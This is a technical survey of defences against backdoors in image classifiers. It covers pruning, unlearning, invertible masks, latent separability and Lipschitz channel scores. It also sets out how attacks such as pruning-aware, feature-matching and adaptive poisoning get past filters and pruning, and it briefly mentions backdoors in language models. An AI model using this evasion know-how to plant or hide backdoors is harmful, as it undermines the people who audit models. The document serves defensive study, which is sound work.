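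Clean unlearning was found to leave the backdoor intact, even though the backdoor neurons' weights are among those that change most. This may be because the changes strengthen those neurons. Lin and colleagues found that clean unlearning increased neurons' activations on triggered images, while unlearning on triggered images decreased them. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) likewise reports that backdoor neurons become more active and responsive after clean unlearning. Strengthening these neurons is probably an easy way to raise the clean loss, because it makes the network misclassify ordinary images.

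Lin and colleagues checked the ranking of neurons by weight change against trigger-activated change, which is the average change in a neuron's output when the trigger is added to an image. At every proportion of neurons they selected, weight change matched trigger-activated change better than average activations or the masks from Adversarial Neuron Pruning and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning did.

The defender selects the 15% of neurons with the largest weight changes, pools their weights, and zeroes the 70% that changed most, applying this to the original network. This removed the BadNets backdoor completely but reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 80.9%, so the zeroed weights clearly included many that the network uses to classify clean images. Zeroing every weight in the selected neurons reduced clean accuracy further, to 69.5% by the time attack success reached zero.

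The defender therefore needs clean images for fine-tuning as well as for unlearning. Ordinary fine-tuning restored most of the accuracy but partly revived some backdoors. Blend's success rate, for example, rose from 0% to 6.4%. Lin and colleagues had found that gradients during unlearning were larger in backdoored networks than in clean ones, so they added a penalty on gradient size to fine-tuning. With the penalty, Blend's success rate rose to only 2.6%.

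Using 2,500 clean images, the complete defence reduced average attack success across eight attacks from 97.3% to 2.2%, while clean accuracy rose slightly, from 91.3% to 91.7%. Fine-tuning alone on the same images left average attack success at 34.8%. It stopped BadNets, but 96.1% of Blend attacks still succeeded, so the zeroing step mattered most for backdoors that survive fine-tuning.

### Pruning by gradient or by weight size

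A defender can use gradients to identify filters that contribute to a backdoor without first ruining the network. In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024), the defender computes the loss on triggered images with their correct labels and scores each filter by the average absolute gradient of its weights. A large gradient suggests that the filter strongly influences the wrong answer. The defender prunes the highest-scoring filter, recomputes the gradients, and repeats until clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit or the loss on triggered images stops improving. The defender then fine-tunes the network on clean images and on triggered images with correct labels.

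Triggered images are hard to obtain. Dunnett and colleagues assume that the defender can reconstruct the attacker's trigger and add it to every clean image, which removes much of the uncertainty that other pruning methods face. Even with this assumption, attack success after the defence, using 1,000 clean images on CIFAR-10, was 3.3% for Blend but 43.6% for BPP, an attack whose trigger reduces the number of colours levels in the image. Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which had no access to the triggers, reduced attack success to 3.6% for Blend and 0.2% for BPP, although it lost more clean accuracy on both networks. Changing a filter with a large gradient would affect the error, but deleting the filter would not necessarily correct it.

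*Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Jiang and Yi, 2024) looks for filters whose weights are unusually large for how much they contribute to clean accuracy. Training commonly includes weight decay, a penalty that shrinks unnecessary weights, so a filter with large weights should normally matter to the network's predictions. A backdoor filter has extra weights for detecting the trigger, so it is larger than its contribution to clean accuracy would justify.

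The method combines three optimisations on clean images:

- **Weight penalty.** The defender learns a mask that keeps the clean loss low while reducing the total size of the filters. Large filters that clean images don't need get low values.
- **Clean suppression.** Some backdoor filters are small and hard to distinguish from unused ones. Before applying the weight penalty, the defender therefore raises the clean loss and shrinks the weights together, which weakens clean neurons faster than backdoor neurons.
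- **Clean preserving.** On the original network, the defender learns a second mask with values between 1 and 2, enlarging filters as far as possible without harming clean accuracy. Important clean filters get high values.

The defender adds the two masks together and prunes the filters with the lowest totals. Li, Jiang and Yi set the threshold to remove 30 filters from each network. With 500 clean images, this pruning cut the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from about 99% to 4.0%. The paper reports an average accuracy loss of 2.19 points, but its results for the individual attacks average to a loss of 0.7 points. Two attacks remained fairly effective. LIRA, which learns its trigger together with the network, succeeded 9.7% of the time, and DFST, which hides its trigger in the style of the image, succeeded 20.4% of the time.

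Li, Jiang and Yi also found filters that contributed to both clean accuracy and the backdoor. A method that can only keep or delete whole filters must therefore either harm clean accuracy or preserve part of the backdoor, however accurately it ranks the filters.

### Invertible pruning masks

In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) test a proposed division of the network's channels by pruning with a mask and with its inverse. The mask should remove the backdoor and keep clean accuracy, while the inverse should remove channels that clean images need and keep the backdoor. If a channel is in the wrong group, at least one of the two pruned networks should behave incorrectly.

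Splitting every channel between the two networks would leave neither with enough to work properly. Each channel therefore has a pruning value a and a selection value s, both between 0 and 1, which determine the mask and its inverse:

mask = σ(k(a − 0.5)) + s σ(k(0.5 − a))

inverse = σ(k(0.5 − a)) + s σ(k(a − 0.5))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and k = 20 makes the rise steep. If s is near 1, both formulas give roughly 1 and both networks keep the channel. If s is near 0, only one network keeps it, and which one depends on whether a is above or below 0.5.

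The defender first learns a and s from clean images, so that the masked network agrees with the original network's predictions and the inverse-masked network does not. Training then alternates between two levels. The inner level creates a substitute for the unknown trigger by finding a perturbation for each clean image:

min over perturbations of D(p̂, p) + A(p̂, p̂_inverse)

Here p and p̂ are the original network's predicted probabilities for the clean and perturbed images, and p̂_inverse is the inverse-masked network's prediction for the perturbed image. A is low when two predictions agree, and D is low when they disagree. The perturbation must therefore change the original network's prediction in a way that persists when the clean channels are removed, which makes the perturbation more likely to use the backdoor.

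The outer level updates a and s to minimise

A(p_mask, p) + A(p̂_mask, p) + D(p_inverse, p) + D(p̂_inverse, p) + A(p̂, p̂_inverse)

plus a penalty on the selection values. The first two terms require the masked network to give the original clean prediction with or without the perturbation. The next two require the inverse-masked network to get both versions wrong, and the last keeps the perturbation effective in that network. All of these terms compare predictions with one another, so clean images provide starting points for the substitute triggers and a record of how the network should behave.

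Learning the mask on clean images first makes some attacks much less successful. On a traffic-sign dataset with ten images per class, omitting this step raised attack success from 1.1% to 56.1% for the input-aware attack and from 1.7% to 21.8% for WaNet. Omitting it made almost no difference against BadNets.

### How results change with less clean data

Wu and Wang repeated their six-attack experiment with 5,000, 500 and 50 clean images. Before any defence, the networks had an average attack success rate of 97.6% and an average clean accuracy of 94.0%. The table gives averages over the six attacks, calculated from the results for each attack.

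| Clean images | Adversarial Neuron Pruning: attack success | Clean accuracy | Fine-Pruning: attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.9% | 93.5% | 2.2% | 86.7% |
| 500 | 1.2% | 92.5% | 21.3% | 92.0% |
| 50 | 2.1% | 87.5% | 34.2% | 90.4% |

Adversarial Neuron Pruning still removed most backdoors with 50 images, but clean accuracy fell. That seems to be enough data to expose the backdoor neurons but too little to protect all the useful ones. Wu and Wang write that attack success always stayed below 5%, but they report 5.7% for the Blend attack at 50 images, with wide variation between runs.

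With even fewer images, the outcome depends heavily on the attack. Hashemifar and colleagues used ten images, one per class, and found that Adversarial Neuron Pruning cut BadNets to 2.3% but left Blend at 100%. In the gradient-pruning paper by Dunnett and colleagues, 20 images gave 2.4% for BadNets and 47.1% for Blend. These experiments suggest that a few clean images can expose a backdoor triggered by a simple patch, but not one whose trigger covers the whole image.

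Adversarial weight masking left an average of 39.1% attack success in the ten-image test, compared with 2.4% for Hashemifar and colleagues' own method. Their method gives each filter a single score based on its gradients, its activations, its correlation with other filters and how strongly its weights can amplify an input. But they chose its pruning threshold from experiments that measured attack success, which a defender could not do.

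Using more clean data can make a defence worse. When Li and colleagues increased the clean set for Reconstructive Neuron Pruning to 5,000 images, attack success generally fell, but clean accuracy against two of the five attacks dropped from nearly 90% to below 30%. Both attacks use complex triggers that cover the whole image. The researchers suspect that the method fails to distinguish these triggers from clean features, so more thorough unlearning leads it to prune clean neurons. With magnitude-based pruning against BadNets, a larger clean set mainly helped to preserve accuracy, which is the more usual pattern.

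The invertible-mask paper has the broadest comparison, covering eight attacks, four network architectures, three datasets and three poisoning rates. The table gives the median attack success and, in brackets, the median loss of clean accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy.

| Clean images per class | Fine-Pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Adversarial weight masking | Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | Invertible masks |
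|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.5 (3.2) | 51.4 (0.0) | 79.0 (0.0) | 71.1 (0.0) | 5.6 (17.3) |
| 10 | 6.0 (6.2) | 25.2 (0.0) | 74.7 (0.0) | 80.6 (0.0) | 4.7 (9.8) |
| 100 | 12.4 (0.4) | 16.7 (0.0) | 66.5 (0.4) | 80.6 (0.0) | 4.2 (6.5) |

Invertible masks had the lowest attack success at every data size, but also the largest accuracy loss. The other optimisation-based methods typically lost no accuracy but left much of the backdoor, which suggests they often pruned too little. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning did far worse here than in its original tests, perhaps partly because the comparison included EfficientNet and a 1% poisoning rate, both of which Li and colleagues had identified as difficult.

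With ten images per class, Fine-Pruning came close to the newer invertible masks method on attack success and lost less accuracy. But invertible masks restored correct answers on triggered images much more often, with accuracy typically about 72% of the original network's clean accuracy, compared with 44% for Fine-Pruning.

Invertible masks can still fail against BadNets, a simple attack. Dunnett and colleagues report that on ImageNette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, BadNets succeeded 90.1% of the time when the defence had ten clean images per class and 63.0% when it had 100. They describe the ImageNette results as closely matching those on the other datasets, but this is true only of the other two attacks they tested there.

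## Why can poisoned and clean inputs look alike inside the network?

Activation clustering and spectral signatures can find poisoned images only if the network represents them differently from clean ones. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, call this condition latent separability. They divide a network into a feature extractor f, which turns an image x into a list of activations f(x), and a final layer, which turns those activations into a prediction. For each class c, the defender collects the activations of all the training images with that label:

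Hᶜ = {f(xᵢ) : yᵢ = c}

yᵢ is the training-set label, which the attacker may have changed. Latent separability means clean and poisoned images form separate clusters within the target class, while images in any other class form a single cluster. Two later filtering methods, SCAn and SPECTRE, also depend on this separation.

If the target class is "bird", this definition compares triggered lorries with real birds, not with ordinary lorries. Adding the trigger to a lorry must change its activations in a backdoored network, because the final layer can't give two different labels to identical activations. But the new activations can lie anywhere that the final layer labels "bird", including among those of real birds.

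A defender who knew the trigger could therefore always find some difference between an image's activations with and without the trigger. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* proposes a repair to shrink this difference, and proves that the network classifies more triggered images correctly as the difference gets smaller.

Activation-based pruning methods rely on conditions that individual neurons must meet. Fine-Pruning works only if backdoor neurons are nearly dormant on clean inputs. The entropy and batch-normalisation tests by Zheng and colleagues work only if clean and poisoned inputs produce clearly different average values in those neurons. Either condition can fail even when poisoned images form a separate cluster once all the layer's neurons are considered together.

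### Why training does not guarantee separation

Qi and colleagues give two explanations for why separation is so common. To classify a lorry as a bird, the network may learn a trigger signal strong enough to outweigh everything else in the image, and only poisoned images contain that signal. The network may also learn the trigger as a shortcut that ignores the rest of the image. It is then learning two almost unrelated tasks, and training does not require it to represent their inputs in the same way.

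These are tendencies, because the training loss depends only on the network's outputs, not on how the network produces them internally. Separation can be weak even when the attacker doesn't try to hide it. *FLARE* (2024) examined networks trained with 10% poisoned data. With all-to-all BadNets, poisoned images stood apart from clean ones in the early and middle layers but less clearly in the deep layers, which most filtering defences use to detect them. With all-to-all WaNet, they didn't clearly stand apart in most layers.

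A backdoor can also work without any neuron that responds only to the trigger. *Fine-Pruning* points out that a trigger could suppress neurons that clean inputs activate. If the trigger silences a neuron that helps the network recognise lorries, the lorry score falls and another class can score highest. A defender who prunes the least active neurons would keep this neuron, because clean lorries activate it. Pruning it anyway would silence it permanently and could cause the same error on clean lorries.

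A trigger could instead change how strongly a neuron fires. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so a neuron that outputs about 2 on clean images could output 10 on triggered ones, and the next layer could respond only to the higher value. *UNIT* (2024) selected the 1% of neurons in one layer that mattered most for classifying poisoned inputs, and found that their activations were much higher on poisoned inputs than on clean ones. Comparing activations on clean and poisoned inputs would reveal such neurons, but looking for neurons that are dormant on clean inputs might not.

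The trigger may also be a feature the target class could naturally have. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. After training on these pictures, a network tended to predict "cat" when the researchers added a hat to an image from another class. Real photographs contain hats, so a defender has little reason to think the poisoned pictures are abnormal.

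Some features work as triggers even when nobody has poisoned the data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes "deer" more likely. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that no method can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without making some assumption about the data or the attack, such as latent separability.

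Clean-label attacks make this overlap more likely. Abbasi and colleagues note that their poisoned images lie on or near the normal range of images for the class, which defeats simple spectral filters. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) found a similar overlap in language models. It identified the 60 internal features that contributed most to each backdoor. In clean-label attacks, the largest group of these features, at least 23 of the 60, also took part in ordinary computation. Backdoors planted with changed labels relied more on isolated features.

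Finally, the same neurons can serve both the clean task and the backdoor if the backdoor depends on small changes in many of them. Suppose the clean outputs of 100 neurons each have a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger raises each neuron's average by 0.5. In any one neuron, clean and poisoned values overlap heavily. But the trigger raises the neurons' sum by 50, and if they vary independently, that sum has a standard deviation of only 10, so the next layer can detect the trigger reliably. A method that examines the whole layer could detect it too, but a test of individual neurons would probably miss it, and pruning any one of the 100 would barely weaken the backdoor.

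### How the KL test loses the signal

The batch-normalisation test by Zheng and colleagues, which measures the KL divergence between a neuron's clean outputs and its stored statistics, shows how quickly the evidence can disappear. Suppose the clean outputs follow N(0, 1), 10% of the training inputs are poisoned, and the poisoned outputs also have a variance of 1 but centre on m. The stored statistics are then

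mean = 0.1m

variance = 1 + 0.09m²

The second term in the variance comes from the gap between the two groups. The table gives the divergence for a large gap and a small one.

| Centre of poisoned outputs | Stored mean | Stored variance | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 4.24 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.0225 | 0.001 |

Reducing the gap by a factor of 12 makes the divergence nearly 300 times smaller, which is too small to distinguish from measurement error. If the defender estimates the clean mean and variance from 500 independent values, chance alone produces an average divergence of about 0.002 in an ordinary neuron. A convolutional channel provides many values per image, which reduces this error, but ordinary neurons can also differ slightly from their stored statistics for other reasons. The entropy test would do no better, because the combined distribution is almost exactly bell-shaped.

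The divergence can also shrink when the trigger has a large effect on the neuron, if real members of the target class have the same effect. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and the neuron detects birds, the target class. Its outputs centre on 6 for birds and poisoned inputs, and on 0 for everything else. The clean outputs now have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 4.24, while the stored values are 1.14 and 6.54. The poisoned inputs change the stored values much as extra birds in the training set would, so the divergence is only 0.06, compared with 0.38 when clean birds left the neuron inactive.

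### The pruning-aware attack

*Fine-Pruning* tested whether an attacker could defeat its pruning step. Pruning relies on backdoor neurons being dormant on clean inputs. In the pruning-aware attack, the attacker controls training and makes the clean task and the backdoor share a small group of neurons. The other neurons are decoys that stay dormant on all inputs, so the defender prunes them first.

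In the face-recognition model, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both clean and triggered inputs. In the speech and traffic-sign models, only 3% to 15% of that layer's neurons were active. Before pruning, the attack had little effect on clean accuracy except in the traffic-sign model, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.0%.

Once the defender had pruned the face model's decoys, further pruning reduced clean accuracy before it reduced attack success. Attack success eventually fell, but by then clean accuracy was below 23%. In the speech model, pruning reduced the ordinary attack's success to 13% while lowering clean accuracy by 4%. Reducing the pruning-aware attack's success to the same level lowered clean accuracy by 55%. In the traffic-sign model, attack success stayed high while clean accuracy fell.

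*Fine-Pruning* argues that fine-tuning can alter a backdoor that shares neurons with the network's normal behaviour. Unlike dormant neurons, these neurons are active on clean inputs, so fine-tuning updates their weights. The table gives the pruning-aware attack's success rate after each defence.

| Model | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
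| Speech | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0.0% |
| Traffic signs | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The combined defence reduced clean accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on the speech model and increased it on the other two. The sticker itself may again cause some of the remaining traffic-sign errors.

The traffic-sign results support the argument about exposure, but the speech results do not. On traffic signs, fine-tuning alone cut the pruning-aware attack's success rate to 41.9% but left the ordinary attack's at 92.1%. On speech, the pruning-aware attack still had a 52.0% success rate after fine-tuning alone, compared with 43.5% for the ordinary attack. Fine-tuning on clean inputs can change the shared weights, but it optimises only for clean accuracy, so the changes need not remove the backdoor.

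It is also unclear why pruning helped so much on speech. *Fine-Pruning* says that pruning removes only decoys in this attack. But deleting neurons that output zero doesn't change a network's predictions, so fine-tuning should have worked about equally well without pruning. The defender probably removed some shared neurons too, because pruning continues until clean accuracy falls.

*Fine-Pruning* doesn't guarantee that its defence will work. If an attacker found weights that kept the backdoor and were already close to a minimum of the clean loss, fine-tuning would barely change them. The defender could add enough random noise to the weights before fine-tuning to remove the backdoor, but this would in effect mean retraining the network from scratch.

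### A clean-label attack that pruning barely affected

Pruning can fail even when the attacker controls only some of the training data. *Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) studied spiking neural networks, whose neurons send brief pulses over time instead of continuous values. The inputs were recordings from cameras that register changes in brightness as separate events. The trigger changed when the events occurred but not how many occurred at each pixel. The attack altered only recordings from the target class and kept their labels.

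Riaño and colleagues then pruned the neurons that fired least on clean recordings, stopping when clean accuracy had fallen by four percentage points. They tested six combinations of dataset and network. Attack success didn't change in three of them, and fell by 12, 25 and 28 percentage points in the others. The standard errors of these drops, over three runs each, were 11, 14 and 27 points, so pruning may have had no reliable effect even there. The researchers did not fine-tune the networks after pruning, so these results don't show whether fine-tuning would have removed the backdoor.

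They argue that a clean-label attack never modifies the weights directly, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that clean inputs already use. This can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary data poisoning with changed labels doesn't modify the weights directly either, and it often produces dormant backdoor neurons. A more important reason may be that each poisoned recording also contained genuine features of the target class, so the network could have learned them together with the trigger.

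Pruning had no effect on several networks, including a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. On that network, spectral signatures detected all the poisoned recordings and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones. Poisoned inputs were therefore easy to separate as a group, even though the neurons that fired least on clean inputs did not carry the backdoor.

### Attacks that match the features

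Feature-matching attacks are designed to remove latent separability. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) considers an attacker who controls training and adds a penalty for differences between clean and poisoned activations. A second network measures these differences by classifying inputs as clean or poisoned from their activations.

On CIFAR-10 with VGG, a convolutional network, filtering with spectral signatures and retraining reduced an ordinary backdoor's success rate to 1.5%, but a backdoor trained with the penalty still succeeded 97.3% of the time. With activation clustering, the rates were 1.9% and 96.2%. Tan and Shokri scored the clustering with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect split and about 0 for a random one. The penalty lowered the index from 0.998 to 0.0006.

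They also tested pruning under conditions that favoured the defender. They used the real trigger to find the neurons whose average activation differed most between clean and triggered inputs, and pruned those first. Against the feature-matching attack on the same network, this removed the backdoor completely only once clean accuracy had fallen to 20%.

How well filtering works depends on which network the defender uses. The poisoned images carried an ordinary white square, and the penalty changed only how the attacker's network represented them. When Tan and Shokri filtered the data with the attacker's network, 1,050 of the 2,241 poisoned images remained, compared with 54 when they used an ordinarily trained network. A defender who has the training data can therefore avoid much of the problem by training a new network and filtering with that.

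*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a defence that trains its own network and steers clean and poisoned features into different branches. The defence reduced the success rate of a feature-matching attack on CIFAR-10 from 80.8% to 1.9%. The paper's explanation is that the attack's concealment doesn't transfer easily to a network trained without the attacker's objective.

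Qi and colleagues asked whether an attacker could reduce separability by changing only the training data. In their attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, some triggered images keep their correct labels, so the network can't fit the data using the trigger alone and has to combine it with other features of the image. The triggers in the training data are also weaker and more varied than the one used in the final attack, which helps scatter the poisoned images among the clean ones while keeping the attack effective.

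The researchers tested these attacks on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled poisoned images. The table compares them with the ordinary versions when the defence is SPECTRE, the strongest of the four filters tested. A lower silhouette score means clean and poisoned images in the target class are harder to separate.

| Attack | Silhouette score | Poisoned images removed | Attack success before | Attack success after |
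|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.47 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.8% |
| Blend | 0.26 | 96.4% | 89.0% | 5.7% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.11 | 6.9% | 76.5% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 0.09 | 0.0% | 97.5% | 94.8% |

The other three filters also failed against the adaptive attacks. Across all four filters, the attack success rate after filtering was at least 62.0% for Adaptive-Blend and 93.1% for Adaptive-Patch. Some filters also performed poorly against ordinary attacks. For example, activation clustering removed none of the images poisoned by the Blend attack, although SPECTRE found nearly all of them, so a filter can fail even when poisoned images are separable from clean ones.

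Hiding the backdoor made it less effective. With no correctly labelled triggered images, Adaptive-Blend succeeded 89.0% of the time, but SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poisoned images. With 450 correctly labelled triggered images, SPECTRE removed none of the poisoned images, but attack success fell to 56.5%. The attacks also became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues used 1,000 mislabelled images. Even in the main experiment, they could still see some difference between the clean and poisoned images when they fitted a boundary using knowledge of which images were poisoned.

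The adaptive attacks don't work equally well on all datasets. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.3% of the training data. Adaptive-Patch then succeeded 92.2% of the time on CIFAR-10, but no more than 3.0% of the time on three other image datasets. Poisoned and clean inputs also look much alike inside a network that never learned the backdoor, so their similarity is evidence of a well-hidden attack only if the attack works.

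### Tests that can still work

If a backdoored network produces similar activations for clean and poisoned inputs, tests that look for a difference between those activations fail, but tests that change the network or examine its weights may still work. Tajalli and colleagues explain that different internal mechanisms can produce similar features, so the backdoor can still depend on a few identifiable neurons even when poisoned inputs look like clean ones inside the network.

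Suppose someone divides a ReLU neuron's output by ten and multiplies its outgoing weights by ten. The network's predictions stay the same, but the trigger now changes the neuron's activation by only a tenth as much. Ranking neurons by this change would place the neuron much lower, even though pruning it would have the same effect as before. Tan and Shokri exploited this weakness in a separate attack that shrank the activations of backdoor neurons. On one traffic-sign model, the defender then pruned clean neurons first, and attack success rose.

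Tajalli and colleagues propose a measure that multiplies a channel's response to the trigger by its influence on later layers. Computing the measure requires the trigger, so it helps researchers study attacks but doesn't help defenders find unknown backdoors.

In one comparison, adaptive attacks left small traces in the features, but their traces in the weights and channels varied. Xu and colleagues similarly found that attacks designed to hide in the features still produced prominent backdoor neurons. Defences that examine or perturb a network's parameters could exploit these neurons. These defences also rely on assumptions that can fail, because an attacker can try to hide the backdoor in the weights too.

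Sensitivity tests have failed against some feature-matching attacks. Adversarial Neuron Pruning failed to stop the feature-collision attack. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested MMBD, a detector that searches for inputs that give one class an unusually large margin over the others. MMBD detected none of ten networks trained with a feature-matching penalty, and the paper's improved version detected 40%.

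A defender who has the training data can also measure how much the poisoned images affect what a network learns, without looking at its activations. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. For a feature such as a red square or a hat, let g(k) be the network's average score for the given label on images with that feature, when the training set contains k other images with it. The feature's strength is

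s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature's strength is the effect of adding one more training image that contains it. The method removes the images with the strongest feature, so it can work even if the network represents those images like clean ones. But a strong natural feature could lead it to remove clean images instead. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this limit because a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a more effective trigger.

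## How can the weights alone reveal a backdoor?

A trigger is usually a small change to an image, but it causes a large change in the network's output. Something in the network must amplify the trigger, and the weights determine how strongly each channel can do so. Zheng and colleagues' Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning scores each channel by how much its weights could amplify a change in the input, then prunes the channels with unusually high scores. The defender needs no images, so the scores don't depend on whether clean and poisoned inputs produce similar activations.

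### How much a channel can amplify a change

The Lipschitz constant of a function g is the smallest number L for which

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. The double bars mean Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. If L is 2, no change in the input can produce a change in the output more than twice as large.

In a linear layer with weight matrix W, the bias cancels when one output is subtracted from another. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector, known as its spectral norm:

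σ(W) = max over z ≠ 0 of ‖Wz‖ / ‖z‖

A matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has a spectral norm of 2. The spectral norm of a matrix with only one row is the Euclidean length of that row, so a channel with weights (3, 4) has a norm of 5.

ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because it never moves two values further apart. When layers follow one another, their constants multiply at worst. If one layer can at most double a change and the next can at most triple it, together they can enlarge it at most sixfold. For channel k in layer l, with weights wₖ, this gives

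Lₖ ≤ ‖wₖ‖ × σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(Wₗ₋₁)

Every channel in a layer has the same layers below it, so the product of spectral norms is the same for all of them. Multiplying every score in a layer by the same number doesn't change their order or which ones are outliers, so the defender can ignore the product and compare only ‖wₖ‖. ResNet-18 also has skip connections, which add an earlier layer's output to a later one. These change the size of the factor, but it is still the same for every channel in a layer.

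The product cancels from the bounds, but the channels may rank differently by their true Lipschitz constants, because each bound is calculated as if the channel responded to whatever the layers below amplify most. Suppose the first layer doubles one coordinate and leaves another unchanged. In the second layer, channel A has weights (0, 3) and channel B has weights (2.5, 0). Their bounds are 6 and 5, so A looks more sensitive. But A depends only on the unchanged coordinate, so its true constant is 3, while B's is 5.

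### Turning the bound into a pruning rule

Writing a convolutional layer as an ordinary matrix means repeating each filter's weights at every position in the image. Computing the spectral norm of this matrix takes a lot of time and memory. Zheng and colleagues instead reshape each channel's filter into a small matrix, with a row for each input channel and a column for each position in the filter. For example, a 3 × 3 filter with 64 input channels becomes a 64 × 9 matrix. The spectral norm of the reshaped filter, σ(Wₖ), replaces ‖wₖ‖.

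The reshaped norm approximates a filter's exact spectral norm and can be smaller than it. For a 3 × 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time, the exact norm is between one and three times the reshaped norm. For example, a filter that reads one input channel and has one weight of 1 and eight zeros has a reshaped norm of 1, and so does one with nine weights of ⅓. The first filter copies the image without amplifying it, but the second triples any uniform change in the image's brightness, except at the edges. Zheng and colleagues justify the approximation by its acceptable results in their experiments.

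Before scoring a channel, the defender merges the convolution with the batch normalisation that follows it, which gives

scoreₖ = σ(Wₖ) × |γₖ| / √(vₖ + ε)

where γₖ, vₖ and ε are the learned scale, stored variance and tiny constant from the batch-normalisation formula. Without merging, the size of a filter would say little about its effect, because batch normalisation cancels any overall scaling of the weights. Merging also raises the scores of channels whose outputs varied little during training. If two channels have the same filter norm and learned scale but stored variances of 1 and 0.01, the second gets a score ten times as high. A channel that detects a rare pattern could therefore score highly whether the pattern is a trigger or a natural feature.

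The defender calculates the mean and standard deviation of the scores in each layer, and prunes every channel for which

scoreₖ > mean + u × standard deviation

The method has only one setting, u, and involves no retraining.

### A few large scores or many slightly raised ones

The cut-off depends on how the high scores are distributed. The table compares two layers of 20 channels, with u = 3.

| Channel norms | Mean | Standard deviation | Cut-off | Pruned |
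|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 at 1.0, one at 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 2.41 | The channel at 3.0 |
| 16 at 1.0, four at 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.20 | 1.70 | None |

Both layers have the same total excess above 1.0, but the rule detects it only when it is all in one channel.

Raising the four high norms would not help, because the cut-off would rise too. If all four were 3.0, the mean would be 1.4 and the standard deviation 0.8, which would put the cut-off at 3.8. In general, if m of K channels share one high norm and the rest share a lower one, the high norms lie √((K − m)/m) standard deviations above the mean, however large they are. With 20 channels, this is about 4.4 for one high norm but only 2 for four.

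For any set of scores, at most 1/(1 + u²) of a layer's channels can exceed the cut-off. This limits pruning to 10% of a layer when u = 3 and 3.8% when u = 5. *Fine-Pruning* had to remove at least 68% of a layer's neurons before attack success collapsed. Removing so few channels helps preserve clean accuracy, but it can disable a backdoor only if the backdoor depends on a few outlying channels. An attacker who expects this defence can try to avoid creating such outliers.

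The rule would probably also remove a few channels from a clean network. If the scores in each layer were normally distributed, about one in 740 would be more than three standard deviations above the mean, which is six or seven of the roughly 4,800 channels in a ResNet-18. Finding a few channels to prune is therefore not evidence of a backdoor.

### Do high-scoring channels respond to the trigger?

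To check whether the scores identify the right channels, Zheng and colleagues compared them with trigger-activated change, a measure they introduced for this purpose. For N test images it is

TACₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Fₖ(xᵢ) − Fₖ(δ(xᵢ))‖

where Fₖ(xᵢ) is the channel's output map for image xᵢ, and δ adds the trigger. Defenders usually can't compute it, because they don't have the trigger.

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) define the measure slightly differently in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, where they average the signed change. If a trigger raises a channel's output by 1 on half the images and lowers it by 1 on the rest, their measure is 0, while the original measure is 1. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also keeps the sign and uses the direction of the change to compare triggers in language models.

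Zheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10 and plotted each channel's bound against its trigger-activated change, separately for each of the 20 convolutional layers. They describe the correlation as strong but give no coefficient. In some layers, a few channels changed far more than the others when the trigger appeared, and most of these also had unusually high bounds.

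Part of this relationship follows from the definition of the Lipschitz constant:

TACₖ ≤ Lₖ × average size of the trigger

A channel with a low Lipschitz constant therefore can't respond strongly to a small trigger. But a high constant means only that some change in the input could strongly affect the channel, and that change might be unrelated to the trigger.

The correlation could also arise without a backdoor. Sticking a yellow square on a stop sign changes many activations even in a clean network. The most sensitive channels would tend to change most and to have high bounds. To separate the backdoor's effect from the trigger's ordinary effect, Tajalli and colleagues divide each channel's trigger-activated change by the change in the corresponding channel of a clean network. Zheng and colleagues do not make this adjustment.

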